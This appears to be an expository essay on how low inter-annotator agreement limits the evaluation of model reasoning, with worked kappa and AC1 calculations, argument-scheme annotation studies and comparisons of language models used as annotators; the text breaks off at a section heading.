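# Low inter-annotator agreement as a ceiling on evaluating model reasoning

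## What annotator agreement measures and why it is read as a limit

Inter-annotator agreement measures how often people who label the same material separately give it the same labels. Researchers in language technology and artificial intelligence use it to check the data they use to train and test models. Many also treat it as a ceiling. They reason that if people agree on only 80% of the answers, no model can do better than 80%, or at least nobody could tell if one did. This idea matters a lot for questions about reasoning, where careful people often disagree.

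An annotator (a person who assigns labels by written guidelines) might have to label how the two premises support the conclusion in this argument: "Heavy trucks use the old bridge every day, and inspectors found cracks in two of its piers last spring. The town should close it." Stab and Gurevych (2016), in *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, give the usual options. In a convergent argument each premise supports the claim individually, and in a linked argument the premises support it only in conjunction. One careful reader picks "convergent", because cracked piers are a reason to close a bridge regardless of its traffic, and daily heavy loads on an old bridge are a worry even if no one has found a crack. Another picks "linked", because many bridges with small cracks stay open and trucks cross sound bridges every day, so only the two facts together justify closing this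 one.

If a model answers "linked" and the answer key has "convergent", the model loses the point. Whether it reasoned badly depends partly on how "convergent" got into the key.

### How a test set gets its answers

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality, interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects, and concluded that labelling is a form of measurement. A team first defines a concept, such as "linked argument". It then turns the definition into an instrument, usually guidelines and a fixed list of labels, which annotators apply to the items. The team should then check the quality of the labels, and most teams do this by looking at agreement between annotators.

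Agreement means little unless the annotators work independently. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) report that the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff requires at least three annotators, chosen by stated criteria, who work separately and follow instructions fixed in advance. Language technology projects often break these conditions by adding rules as odd cases turn up, employing long-standing collaborators who agree because they know the project's purpose, or letting annotators discuss hard cases. These practices may well improve the labels, but the agreement figure no longer shows that outside annotators with the same guidelines would produce the same labels.

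The team then reduces the several labels on each item to one gold label, the answer the test treats as correct. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, list the usual ways: an expert decides, the annotators discuss the item until they agree, or the majority label is used. Some teams delete the disputed items. Harvey and colleagues note that a majority label is sometimes called "silver", with "gold" reserved for an expert's label, but a test scores models against either in the same way.

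*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) describes a statistical alternative from 1979, the method of Dawid and Skene, which infers the true labels and each annotator's error rates together. It starts with a guess at every item's label, uses that guess to estimate how often each annotator confuses one label with another, reweighs the votes using those rates, and repeats. A reliable annotator's vote therefore counts for more. But the method assumes that every item has exactly one true label, so it rates a reader who keeps dissenting on cases like the bridge as a less accurate annotator, however good the reader's reasons.

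The model's accuracy is the share of items on which its answer matches the gold label. Each item counts equally, whether the annotators were unanimous or split two to one.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is observed agreement, Po, the share of items that two annotators label alike. It includes matches that happen by chance. Two people who choose between two labels at random will match on half the items on average, and with three labels on a third, so using fewer labels raises Po even if the annotators are no more reliable. Chance agreement also rises when one label is much more common than the others. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, 95% of items belong in one category. Two annotators who labelled at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of items, so a real pair with 90% agreement has done worse than chance.

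The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed the standard correction in 1960:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Here Pe is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement the annotators achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. Full agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and anything worse than chance is negative. Cohen's κ calculates Pe from how often each annotator uses each label. If one uses "linked" for 30% of items and the other for 40%, they would both use it by chance on 12% (0.3 × 0.4). Pe is the sum of these products over all the labels.

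Fleiss' κ measures agreement among more than two annotators. It takes the share of annotator pairs that agree on each item and averages this over the items. A two-to-one vote, for example, has one agreeing pair out of three, or 0.33. Chance agreement is calculated from all the annotators' labels pooled together. Despite its name, Fleiss' κ generalises an older coefficient, Scott's π, and not Cohen's κ. Artstein and Poesio blame the name for much of the later confusion.

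Krippendorff's α is calculated from disagreement instead: α = 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used when some labels are missing, and it lets researchers give some disagreements more weight than others, so that "weak" against "very weak" counts less than "weak" against "strong". Different weights give different values of α for the same data. With unordered labels and many items, α is nearly the same as Fleiss' κ.

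Gwet's AC1 keeps Cohen's formula but calculates Pe differently. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) assumes that chance agreement occurs only when an annotator guesses, and estimates the amount of guessing from how evenly the labels are distributed. For two labels, this gives Pe = 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of items given one of the labels, averaged across annotators.

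The choice between these coefficients can matter a great deal. Suppose two annotators mark each of 100 steps from worked solutions as "correct" or "faulty", and then do the same for another 100 in which faults are rare.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark "correct" | 40 | 90 |
| Both mark "faulty" | 30 | 2 |
| Only annotator A marks "faulty" | 15 | 4 |
| Only annotator B marks "faulty" | 15 | 4 |
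| Observed agreement | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Chance agreement, as κ defines it | 0.505 | 0.887 |
| Cohen's κ | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Krippendorff's α | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.41 | 0.91 |

In the first set each annotator marks 55 steps "correct" and 45 "faulty". Chance agreement is therefore 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505, and κ = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.39. In the second set the counts are 94 and 6, chance agreement rises to 0.887, and κ is 0.033 / 0.113, or about 0.29. (Fleiss' κ equals Cohen's here, because the two annotators use the labels at the same rates.)

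The annotators agree far more often on the second set, but their κ is lower. Chance alone would produce 88.7% agreement, and they exceeded that by 3.3 of a possible 11.3 points. Each annotator flagged six steps as faulty, but they agreed on only two of them. Artstein and Poesio show algebraically that when one label is rare, κ is roughly the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other confirms. Here that share is 2/6, or 0.33, and subtracting a correction of 0.04 gives a κ of 0.29.

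Statisticians disagree about whether this prevalence effect is a defect. Gwet thinks it is, and gives an example in which two raters both put 118 of 125 people in the same category and disagreed about the other seven. Agreement is 94.4%, but Scott's π is slightly below zero. Wongpakaran and colleagues recommend AC1 in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), after finding the same effect in psychiatric interviews. For one diagnosis, two raters agreed on "no" for nine patients out of ten and disagreed about the tenth, which gave a κ of 0 and an AC1 of 0.89.

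Artstein and Poesio defend the low value. When nearly everything falls under one label, two people can agree by applying it indiscriminately, so the evidence that they can tell the categories apart comes from their agreement on the rare label. Their view seems better for checking reasoning. Two annotators who never read the steps and each marked a random 94% of them "correct" would match on about 88.7% of the steps, with a κ of 0 and an AC1 of about 0.87. Gwet's model rules out such annotators by assuming that guessers choose both labels equally often. Anyone who hires annotators to catch the occasional faulty step needs to know that when one annotator flags a step, the other flags it too a third of the time, although that estimate is shaky because it rests on only ten flagged steps in all.

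### What counts as enough

Papers usually describe the coefficient with a word. On the most common scale, a κ of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", up to 0.60 is "moderate", up to 0.80 is "substantial", and anything higher is "almost perfect". Stab and Gurevych, for instance, report that their annotators marked up the structure of persuasive essays with "substantial agreement". The scale's inventors called its divisions arbitrary. Wongpakaran and colleagues compare three such scales, and a κ of 0.78 is "substantial" on one, "good" on another and "excellent" on the third. Content analysts, who code texts for social research, would draw only tentative conclusions from 0.78 because they look for more than 0.8. Krippendorff later called even that threshold "a pretty low standard".

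Words such as "fair" and "almost perfect" also don't carry over from one coefficient to another. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a review of rater statistics in radiology, warns against reading AC1 on a scale made for κ. On that scale, the same labels for the second set of 100 steps would show "fair" agreement by κ and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1.

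Language technology teams have typically discarded data with a κ below about 0.67. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman doubt that any such threshold can identify a good test set. In their model, annotators always agree on easy items and flip coins on hard ones. If two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items, with two equally common labels, κ is 0.8, but as many as 125 of those agreements could be due to chance (at 95% confidence). If five annotators are unanimous on only 660 of 1,000 items, κ may be about 0.64, and those 660 items make a gold standard with at most 5% noise, because five coin flips seldom all match. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman grant that coin-flipping is a crude model of how people think. Still, it shows that a data set with a low overall κ can contain a large, trustworthy subset.

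### Reliable labels and valid ones

Agreement is evidence of reliability, which is whether a measurement repeats. Validity is whether it measures what its users think it measures. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition for validity, because when annotators disagree, either some of them are wrong or the labels do not suit the material. But reliability does not guarantee validity, since two people who share a prejudice can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Harvey and colleagues add that annotators can all misread the guidelines in the same way. If the guidelines for the bridge argument told people to choose "linked" whenever the word "and" joins two premises, agreement would be close to perfect, but the labels would have nothing to do with how the premises support the claim.

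Researchers have often been unclear about what agreement coefficients measure. Craggs and McGee Wood (2005) found colleagues using the same kind of coefficient to measure labelling accuracy, the objectivity of decisions, and how well researchers understand the judgments they ask for. Of these three interpretations, accuracy is the one that agreement alone cannot support.

### Why annotators differ

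An agreement coefficient counts disagreements regardless of cause. Published lists of causes vary. Harvey and colleagues list five, while *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), which covers the labelling of online toxicity, lists four, including "true" randomness. Most disagreements about reasoning come from error, unclear guidelines, ambiguous text, or different standards or values.

An error is a label that its own annotator would withdraw on review, or one that breaks the guidelines, for example when somebody skims the bridge argument and clicks the wrong box. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Carelessness explains only part of this inconsistency. Beigman Klebanov and colleagues asked people to look again at passages they had marked as metaphors four to eight weeks earlier. Some withdrew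 their own markings, apparently because the cases were borderline and they decided them differently the second time.

Guidelines fail when they leave a case open. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of "Berlin decided", where Berlin could be a location or an organisation. One more sentence in the guidelines would settle it. The bridge readers may have the same problem if nobody told them how much support a premise must give by itself to count as independent.

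When the ambiguity is in the text rather than the guidelines, the missing information is about the item. Whether a post that contains a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which the annotator may not know. Likewise, the remark about trucks could be about wear on the bridge or about how many people a collapse would hurt, and only the writer could say which. However, ambiguity in the text is hard to separate from ambiguity in the guidelines. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) defines ambiguity as an interaction between an item and the guidelines, and distinguishes it from difficulty. An expert would know how to label a difficult item but would be no better than anyone else at labeling an ambiguous one.

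Annotators can also disagree when they understand both the guidelines and the text. One person reading about a bridge may think any structural crack is reason enough to close a road, while another wants to know first who is at risk. Values measurably affect some labels, and Xu and Jurgens report that moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does. For less socially charged tasks, demographic traits do not consistently explain who gives which label, so a team cannot assume that sorting annotators by age or sex will reveal two standards of evidence.

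The share of disagreement that comes from each cause varies widely, and people also disagree about which cause applies. *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024) traced conflicting labels for names of people, places and organisations to ambiguous text, changed guidelines or annotator error. Error accounted for 10.5% of the disagreements in one comparison, 41.5% in another and 67.2% in a third. When two assessors sorted 50 disputed English names by cause, their κ was 0.62. The cause could also depend on the guidelines. When one annotator labelled a supermarket as a place and another labelled it as a company, the conflict counted as an error under the Bavarian guidelines but would have counted as a guideline change under the English ones.

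Asking annotators to review their own disagreements may work better. The annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a data set on the reasoning in toxic comments, did this. They had at first chosen exactly the same answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected their errors and set aside pairs of answers that were both right at once, the figure was at least 72% for every question. They attributed most of the remaining disagreements to different readings that each side accepted as legitimate.

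Review removes errors, and better instructions or more context can settle many of the open cases. These steps don't resolve disagreements between annotators who hold different standards, so a team must either choose one standard or keep the spread of answers as a "soft label".

### Three versions of the ceiling

*Humanly certifying superhuman classifiers* (2023) describes a common practice in which researchers who cannot observe the truth treat the combined human labels as the truth and the agreement between the humans as the best possible performance. In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, Boguslav and Cohen (2017) collected six explicit statements of this idea from the literature, none of which cited a source for it. The six do not all make the same claim, and the agreement ceiling is three separate claims.

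The strongest claim is that a model cannot exceed human agreement. One paper holds that average agreement figures "should be seen as upper bounds on the accuracy of any classifier". *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses simulations to reject this view, which it defines as the claim that a model's agreement with an annotator cannot be higher than the agreement between two annotators. The claim is appealing because the model learned the task from people's labels, so it seems odd that it should agree with each of them more than they agree with one another.

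In another of the six statements, Resnik and Lin make a more cautious claim, that agreement "defines the upper limit on our ability to measure automated performance". On this view, a model can score above human agreement, but no one can interpret the excess. If annotators match each other on 80% of items and a model matches the gold labels on 90%, the extra ten points could reflect better judgment or the adjudicator's habits, which the model picked up in training. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, showed how the second can happen. When disagreements follow a pattern, a model can learn the pattern along with the task, and its score then overstates its real performance.

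The remaining claim is that comparing models cannot reveal which is better. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman show how this could happen with their 900 agreed items, of which 125 might be hard items whose labels matched by chance. Two models that are equally good on the easy items could differ by up to 35 answers, or 3.9% of the test, through luck on the hard ones. This bound is loose, and the normal approximation, which they recommend for larger numbers of hard items, lowers it to about 16 answers, or 1.8%. With either bound, a real improvement smaller than the bound would be indistinguishable from noise.

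Researchers have acted on this belief. Richie and colleagues cite Hill and colleagues, who judged in 2015 that models had reached the agreement ceiling on existing tests of word relatedness, such as WordSim-353. Hill and colleagues concluded that those tests could no longer guide progress, and paid for a new set of human ratings, SimLex-999, on which models at the time still fell well short of human agreement.

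Some of the three claims can be true when others are false. A model might exceed human agreement even if no one can say what the excess means, and a test too noisy to rank two strong models may still distinguish a strong model from a weak one.

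## Argument schemes: people and models naming the same inference differently

Two people who agree that the premises of the bridge argument are "linked" can still disagree about what kind of reasoning it is. One might say the town wants to keep drivers safe and closing the bridge is a way to do so, while another might say the cracks are a sign of a weak bridge. They have picked different argument schemes, which are named patterns of everyday inference. Most researchers who label schemes start from *Argumentation Schemes*, a 2008 book by Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno that describes 60 main schemes, including argument from expert opinion, from popular practice and from waste.

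An argument that fits a scheme gives a reason to accept its conclusion, but later information can overturn that reason. If an engineer says a bridge is unsafe, people should believe it unless, say, the engineer turns out to specialise in aircraft. Walton's schemes therefore come with critical questions about the usual ways each scheme fails. For an argument from expert opinion, the questions include whether the person is an expert in the relevant field and whether other experts agree.

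Some evaluators now apply these questions to language models. *TRACE* (2026), a method for auditing the reasoning of AI agents, scores an argument partly by the share of applicable critical questions it answers. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) bases a test of models' moral reasoning on Walton's schemes. An evaluator has to name an argument's scheme before knowing which critical questions apply, so evaluators who name different schemes will ask different questions.

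### Two schemes that are easy to confuse

| | Practical reasoning | Argument from values |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | The speaker has a goal, G | The speaker judges that a value, V, is positive |
| Second premise | Action A is a means to G | If V is positive, that supports pursuing G |
| Conclusion | The speaker should do A | V is a reason to stay committed to G |
| One critical question | What other goals might conflict with G? | Is V really positive? |

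(Both questions follow the templates in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), the winning entry in a contest to generate critical questions automatically.)

Practical reasoning and argument from values are clearly different on paper, but Visser, Lawrence and colleagues (2020) report in *Annotating Argument Schemes* that two trained annotators disagreed over which one applied to a remark from a 2016 presidential debate. Hillary Clinton had proposed paying for new programmes by taxing the wealthy, and said it was time that the wealthy and corporations "paid their fair share to support this country". One annotator chose practical reasoning, presumably because the taxes are a means to a goal. The other chose argument from values, presumably because of the appeal to fairness. Neither choice looks like a mistake. Walton's book includes a subtype, "value-based practical reasoning", that would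 suit the remark well, but the annotators could choose only from the 60 main schemes.

Suppose a model, asked to criticise Clinton's remark, writes that higher taxes might push investment abroad and that closing loopholes could raise the same money, but doesn't discuss what a fair share would be. An evaluator who has labelled the remark as practical reasoning will probably be satisfied, since the criticism includes a conflicting goal and another means, while one who has labelled it as an argument from values will think the criticism misses the point.

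### How far people agree

Published agreement on argument schemes ranges from close to chance to fairly high. *Towards Feasible Guidelines for the Annotation of Argument Schemes* (Musi, Ghosh and Muresan, 2016) reports agreement near the bottom of that range. Nine graduate students with no background in linguistics or argumentation read the guidelines on their own, then labelled 30 short persuasive essays, with three students per essay. Stab and Gurevych had already marked the claims and premises, so the students only had to identify how one supported the other. They chose from eight schemes, taken from the Argumentum Model of Topics rather than from Walton's taxonomy, or "NoArgument" if the premise did not support the claim.

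Fleiss' κ was 0.1. All three students agreed on 30 of the 302 relations, and at least two agreed on 179. A majority vote could not have produced a gold label for the other 123 relations (41%). Each relation allows three pairwise comparisons between students, or 906 in total. All three pairs match in a unanimous relation and one matches in a two-to-one vote, so 239 pairs matched, or 26%. Chance alone would give about 18%, based on how often the students used each label.

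Using broader labels can raise the percentage of matching annotations without significantly improving agreement beyond chance. When Musi and colleagues merged the eight schemes into three groups, at least two students agreed on 260 of the 302 relations, yet κ did not change significantly. Pairs of students now matched about 46% of the time, but with fewer labels, chance agreement had risen to about 42%. A researcher who reports only percentages would miss this. Visser and colleagues describe an earlier project on school science interviews whose author collapsed nine of Walton's schemes into four labels, apparently only to improve agreement. The project then reported 90% and 84% agreement on two texts, with no correction for chance.

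The students often confused practical evaluation with causal argument. In a "practical evaluation", a judgment that something is good or bad supports advice about what to do. One essay argued that a certain kind of advertising harms children, and that advertising for alcohol and cigarettes should therefore be illegal. Musi and colleagues classify this as practical evaluation, but some students called it causal. Pairs of students split between these two labels 82 times, more often than they agreed on practical evaluation. The guidelines contributed to the confusion by listing the word "should" as a clue to both schemes.

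For a second round, the researchers rewrote the guidelines and used one expert and two non-experts, whom they trained for two hours. They chose the ten essays with the lowest agreement, and κ on these rose from −0.01 to 0.311. The expert did not cause the rise, since the two non-experts scored 0.307 between themselves. But the researchers changed the annotators, the training and the guidelines together, so it is unclear which change helped. Some of the rise was also to be expected without any change, because essays chosen for low agreement probably scored low partly by chance. Nearly half of the matches in the second round were on "NoArgument", against 15% in the first, so part of what the annotators had learned was to recognise when there was no scheme to name.

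Visser and colleagues got far higher agreement with far more labels. They started from 505 inferences that an earlier team had marked in the first televised debate between Clinton and Donald Trump. Two annotators who already knew argument schemes labelled the inferences, using a decision tree of yes-or-no questions to choose from all 60 of Walton's schemes or a fallback label if none fitted. Cohen's κ was 0.723.

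The κ of 0.723 comes from a random 10.2% of the inferences, which is 51 or 52 items, fewer than the number of available labels. Given how common each scheme is in the debate, that κ means the annotators agreed on about 38 items. With a sample this small, the pair's true κ could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.85. The sample provides even less evidence about particular schemes. Argument from values occurs 15 times in the whole debate, so the sample would probably include only one or two cases, and the tax remark may have been half of the evidence on whether annotators can recognise that scheme.

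Lindahl, Borin and Rouces Gonzalez (2019), in *Towards Assessing Argumentation Annotation*, removed most of these supports. They gave two linguistics students 30 Swedish newspaper editorials from 1973 with no arguments marked. The students had Walton's book, a list of 30 schemes, three practice editorials and one discussion with the project leader. One found 345 arguments and the other 195.

Much of that gap came from how they counted. If a conclusion had six premises, one student tended to record six arguments and the other tended to record one. Because the students had created their own items, Lindahl and colleagues could not use κ, which needs a fixed list. They used a Dice overlap instead:

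overlap = 2m / (a₁ + a₂)

Here m is the number of matches, and a₁ and a₂ are the numbers of arguments each annotator found. The students marked the same conclusion 71 times and chose the same scheme for 9 of those. The paper gives scheme agreement over all arguments as 0.02, which is 9/540, but its formula doubles the matches and gives 0.03.

| | Essays, first round | Essays, second round | Election debate | Editorials |
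|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments marked in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Annotators | 9 untrained students, 3 per essay | 2 trained non-experts and 1 expert | 2 with prior knowledge of schemes | 2 linguistics students |
| Guidance | Written guidelines | Revised guidelines and a two-hour session | Decision tree | Walton's book and three practice texts |
| Labels | 9 | 9 | 61 | 30 |
| Measure | Fleiss' κ | Fleiss' κ | Cohen's κ | Dice overlap |
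| Agreement | 0.1 | 0.311 | 0.723 | 0.02 (0.03 by the formula) |

The four figures in the bottom row don't all measure the same thing. The overlap for the editorials could not have exceeded 0.72, even if every one of the 195 arguments had matched one of the 345. It also counts an argument as a disagreement about its scheme when only one student noticed the argument.

Differences in segmentation explain only part of the disagreement. In 20 cases the two students marked the same conclusion and at least one of the same premises, which is fairly close to what the debate annotators had to work with, but they chose the same scheme in only 2. One editorial said that energy "is not unlimited" and concluded that people had to economise. Both students marked exactly that premise and conclusion, but one called it an argument from consequences and the other an argument from sign.

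The two students seem to have developed their own habits in choosing schemes. One used "argument from evidence to a hypothesis" 105 times, while the other used it 6 times. The second student most often chose "argument from correlation to cause", using it 42 times compared with the first student's 5. These schemes overlap, and Lindahl and colleagues suggest that one might be a special case of the other. When they sorted the schemes into broader groups, the matches on shared conclusions rose from 9 to 17 out of 71. A decision tree would probably have removed more of these differences by giving both students the same criteria for choosing between schemes.

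Visser and colleagues developed their decision tree for argument schemes into a numbered key like the ones biologists use to identify species. The first question is whether an argument relies on a source, such as an expert or public opinion, and each answer leads to a narrower question. If an argument relies partly on a source and partly on something else, two careful annotators will both put it in whichever branch comes first. This makes the labels more reliable, but it makes them more valid only if the order of the questions reflects something about the argument.

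*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) offers better evidence about guidelines alone than the essay study, because the same three annotators worked through successive versions. They judged whether tweets about immigration and COVID-19 left a premise or conclusion unstated. On the first set of 36 tweets, α was 0.018. Agreement improved after the annotators had to write out each argument's premises and conclusion and identify its scheme. After the team also defined which topics counted, α reached 0.454 on the third set. Practice and easier tweets may have contributed to this rise, and α measures agreement on the missing parts, not the schemes, but the result fits the idea that vague instructions cause a lot of disagreement.

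On the fourth set α fell back to 0.310, even though two of the three annotators had a κ of 0.746 with each other. A later review found that, despite this agreement, one of these two had been producing runs of off-topic or badly structured answers, especially towards the end of a set. Pastor and Oostdijk suspect lapses of attention or mental overload, and they left this annotator out of the final round.

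### A different catalogue

Perhaps the trouble is Walton's list. It grew out of examples of real arguments, and nothing in that process stops two schemes from covering the same case. Jean Wagemans, an argumentation theorist in Amsterdam, built the Periodic Table of Arguments from general principles instead. An annotator makes three separate decisions:

- Is the argument first-order or second-order? Most arguments are first-order. In a second-order argument, the premise is about the conclusion as a whole, as in "We use only 10% of our brains, because Einstein said so."
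- Do the premise and conclusion share a subject or a predicate? "The bridge should close, because the bridge is cracked" keeps the subject and changes the predicate, so it is a "predicate argument".
- Is each statement one of fact, value or policy? In the bridge example, a fact supports a policy.

The first two questions each have two answers, and there are nine combinations of statement types, which gives 2 × 2 × 9 = 36 types of argument.

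Visser and colleagues also had their annotators label the same debate this way. Agreement (κ) was 0.851 on subject or predicate, 0.778 on fact, value or policy, and 0.658 on first-order or second-order. The last figure is another case of the prevalence effect. The annotators matched on 98% of the inferences, but only 11 of the 505 were second-order, so chance agreement was very high. Agreement on the final type was 0.689, which is indistinguishable from the 0.723 for Walton's schemes on a sample of about 52 items.

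The Periodic Table also left more inferences unclassified, 85 of the 505 compared with 14 under Walton's list, because an argument got no type if an annotator could not answer one of the three questions. A team could raise its κ by sending hard cases to a fallback label like this, since two annotators who both leave an item unclassified count as agreeing.

The annotators had particular trouble separating values from facts. Trump said that the man who set up Clinton's "illegal server" was taking the Fifth Amendment, that is, refusing to testify. One annotator called this a statement of fact, and the other, who may have been thinking of the word "illegal", called it a statement of value. The essay students had similar trouble separating causes from evaluations, as did the debate annotators separating goals from values when they used Walton's list. Since annotators had similar trouble with three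 catalogues of such different designs, the catalogues are probably not the only problem. People often describe and judge a thing in the same sentence, and a single label can capture only one of the two.

### Errors and rival readings

Better guidelines can't settle a disagreement when both annotators have followed them. Researchers disagree about how common such cases are. Hautli-Janisz, Schad and Reed proposed a taxonomy of disagreements in 2022, after studying annotations of political debates. An *annotation error* breaks the guidelines. *Fuzzy language* is vague enough that several analyses are valid. An *ambiguous* passage has two clearly separate readings. Errors made up most of the disagreement in their data.

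*Disagreement in Argumentation Annotation* (Lindahl, 2024) examines Swedish political tweets and online forum threads. Annotators marked what each tweet was for or against and which passages of each thread contained argumentation, but they did not label argument schemes. Many of their conflicts were over where a passage began and ended, and Lindahl judged that both versions were usually defensible. In one tweet, some annotators marked "to not discriminate" as something the tweet's author was for, while others left out "to not" and marked "discriminate" as something the author was against. An automatic comparison would count these annotations as contradictory, even though the annotators had understood the author in the same way.

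The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The guidelines for the Swedish texts let annotators mark passages of any length, so annotators could disagree about length without breaking a rule. Under a stricter rule, some of the same disagreements would have been errors. Lindahl also looked at fewer examples than Hautli-Janisz and colleagues, and did not estimate what share of all disagreements were rival readings.

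Some disagreements between annotators were not firm. When only one annotator had marked a passage as argumentation, the others often agreed with the marking after discussing it. Perhaps they had been paying attention to something else.

The forum annotations also show that annotators can agree on a passage but interpret its argument differently. Three people marked exactly the same passage, about whether a three-year-old should be grateful that a parent's partner had moved in, so the agreement score for that passage would be perfect. But when they summarised it in their own words, one wrote that the child had nothing to be grateful for, and another wrote that the child was too small to understand the sacrifice. Those are different arguments, and an evaluator would ask different questions to test each one.

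In preliminary experiments, Pastor and Oostdijk found that models trained on all the annotators' answers could detect unstated premises and conclusions better than models trained on majority labels. The gains were largest on the tweets on which the annotators disagreed most. If the disagreements were mostly errors, majority labels should have worked better, so the result suggests that the minority answers contained information, at least in that data set.

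### When models do the labelling

In *LLMs as annotators of argumentation*, Lindahl (2025) gave the same 30 editorials from 1973 to two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model received descriptions of the 30 schemes, without worked examples, and had to find the arguments as well as label them. GPT-4o found 187 arguments and Claude found 372, a gap similar to the one between the two students.

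The models agreed with each other more than the students did on whether each token, a word or piece of a word, belonged to any argument. Krippendorff's α was 0.26 between the models and 0.15 between the students. Lindahl reports that the models also agreed more often on schemes, but gives no coefficient. All four annotators marked the same conclusion in just 25 arguments, and they shared a premise in only 6 of those.

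The models' higher agreement may come from making the same mistakes rather than from being better at the task. Krippendorff's condition that annotators work independently is hard to meet with language models, because different companies train them on much of the same public text. Both models here also received the same instructions.

GPT-4o and Claude both used "argument from consequences" more than any other scheme, for 31% of GPT-4o's arguments and 23% of Claude's. That scheme is general enough to fit almost any recommendation, so two annotators who choose it whenever they are unsure will often match. If the models had instead been finding the arguments that careful people find, adding their annotations to the students' should have raised agreement. But adding GPT-4o's lowered α from 0.15 to 0.03, and adding Claude's left it about the same, at 0.16.

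Newer models show the same gap on one of Wagemans' three questions. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), GPT-5.1 and GLM-5.2 agreed with each other at a κ of 0.751 when sorting statements into fact, value and policy. Two members of the research team reached 0.450 on a sample of 100. GPT-5.1's agreement with one of them was also about 0.45, but with the other it was 0.683. The paper interprets this as the model falling within the range of human variation, which seems fair. But this doesn't show that the model is right, because nobody has established that the person it agreed with more was the better judge.

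Models don't always agree with each other either. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), three models labelled 10,600 turns of conversations about charitable giving with 41 persuasion strategies, and κ between pairs of models was only 0.38 to 0.54. No one has measured how well people agree when using those 41 labels, so the low κ could come from weak models or from a list that nobody could apply consistently.

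A benchmark with a single answer key hides this problem. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) collects 46 existing argumentation tasks, one of which asks models to sort arguments into seven schemes. At least one of the seven, "false cause", is better known as a fallacy. The paper scores models by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each label and averages over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. GPT-4.1, now an old model, did best of the 11 models, averaging 0.56 over the scheme task and four other tasks on reasoning in arguments. Its average fell to 0.465 when it was told to think step by step.

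Ajjour and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning does not suit these tasks. Their error analysis found real failures, such as models ignoring instructions or handling emotional language poorly. But on the scheme task, longer reasoning might also lead a model to a defensible label that differs from the key. The score cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and estimating how far above 0.56 a perfect reasoner would score requires knowing how often careful people would dispute the key.

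### An answer key for legal arguments

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) needed an answer key for types of legal argument, but their annotators disagreed. The study used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland that had divided the judges. Four models wrote submissions for each side, and other models decided who should win. To find out what kinds of argument had persuaded the judging models, Suttle and Lillis needed to label each argument as one of four types, based on the work of the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick: arguments from the text of the law, from its purpose, from its place in the legal system, and from precedent.

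Two research assistants labelled 50 submissions. Their agreement (κ) was 0.478 on the type of the first argument, 0.492 on the last and 0.424 on the main one. They also counted the arguments in each submission, and their counts matched for only one. The instructions defined an argument as "a freestanding point which directly supports the overall position", but one assistant consistently drew broader boundaries and found fewer arguments. The same problem arose with the Swedish editorials, but here the annotators had a written definition.

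The paper's first author then created a gold standard by choosing between the assistants' two answers. If the assistants used the four types about equally often, a κ of 0.424 corresponds to 57% raw agreement, so one person would have settled the main argument in about 21 of the 50 submissions. Limiting the choice to two existing answers kept the author from imposing a third, but it also meant the gold standard could not record that both answers were reasonable.

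Next, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled every submission in the study, and Suttle and Lillis checked its labels against the key. Its accuracy was 70% on the type of the first argument, 60% on the last and 50% on the main one. They call this adequate, pointing out that even the lowest figure is significantly better than chance and that, when they reviewed a subset of the disagreements, they found both labels reasonable in most cases.

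The comparison with chance is weaker than it looks because one label was so common. According to Claude's labels, purpose was the main argument in 36% of GPT-5.1's submissions and in 55% to 66% of those by the other three models, an average of about 53% across the four. If the 50 submissions in the key had a similar mix, labelling every one "purpose" would have scored about as well as Claude did. Claude was also one of the four models that wrote the submissions, so it was labelling some of its own work.

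The review of disagreements is better evidence, and most of Claude's departures from the key may well have been defensible. If so, many of the key's labels were only one of two defensible choices, and matching them was a poor test of the model. It would have been more informative to keep both assistants' answers and count how often Claude gave a label that neither had chosen.

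## Whether a model can score above human agreement

A model can agree with each of two people more often than they agree with each other, sometimes without reasoning any better than they do. The strongest form of the agreement ceiling, that no model can do this, is therefore false. The two research assistants who labelled the legal submissions agreed on the main argument perhaps 57% of the time, but a model could agree with each of them more often than that.

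### If every item has one right answer

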